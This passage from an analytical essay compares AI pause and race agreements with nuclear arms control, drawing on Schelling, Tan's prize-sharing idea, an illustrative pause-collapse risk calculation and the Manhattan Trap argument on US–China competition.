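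Tan suggests making the winner share the prize or pay for the risk it imposes. With the numbers above and a 50 per cent chance of control, the winner would have to give its rival about 49.5 per cent of the prize to close the suicide region. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that such remedies need an authority over both countries, and that none exists. It instead proposes a voluntary fund that would spend some of the gains from the race on safety research. Even then, nobody could force a country that had won a decisive advantage to keep its promise to share.

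### The alternative to each agreement

Schelling compared a world without nuclear weapons with a nuclear balance that had lasted for decades. The alternative to an AI pause is continued competition to build more powerful systems, which has no comparable record of stability. Ferguson (2026) argues in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* that AI lacks the strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War.

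This makes it easier to justify an unstable pause than an unstable world without nuclear weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, that a pause that lasts its planned length cuts this to 10 per cent, and that a pause that collapses raises it to 30 per cent because of the overhang. A pause then lowers the total risk if its chance of collapse is below one half. But if racing carries only a 10 per cent risk, a lasting pause cuts it to 8 per cent, and the risk after a collapse stays at 30 per cent, the chance of collapse has to be below about 9 per cent. Two people who agree about the overhang can therefore disagree about a pause.

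The nuclear record is also less reassuring than it looks. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. An OpenAI paper calls the early Cold War perhaps the closest historical analogue for AI and attributes its outcome partly to luck. Those years included a race between two powers that had not yet learned to live with each other's weapons, so the period resembles continued AI racing more than the settled deterrence Schelling wanted to protect.

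*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have a strong reason to go to war to stop it from being built. A race would also make loss of control more likely and could undermine liberal democracy. The paper concludes that the United States and China face a problem of trust, since each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. This conclusion depends on both governments seeing the danger in the same way. A government that expects to keep control of its AI, and fears living under its rival's AI more than it fears an accident, may see its choice as between winning the race and losing it.

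Governments also have less evidence about the dangers of AI than they had about nuclear war. Baker notes that nuclear negotiations began after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the risks of AI were still speculative in 2023. A serious AI accident might provide that evidence, but Tan doubts that it would stop a race, because the prize for winning would be just as large.
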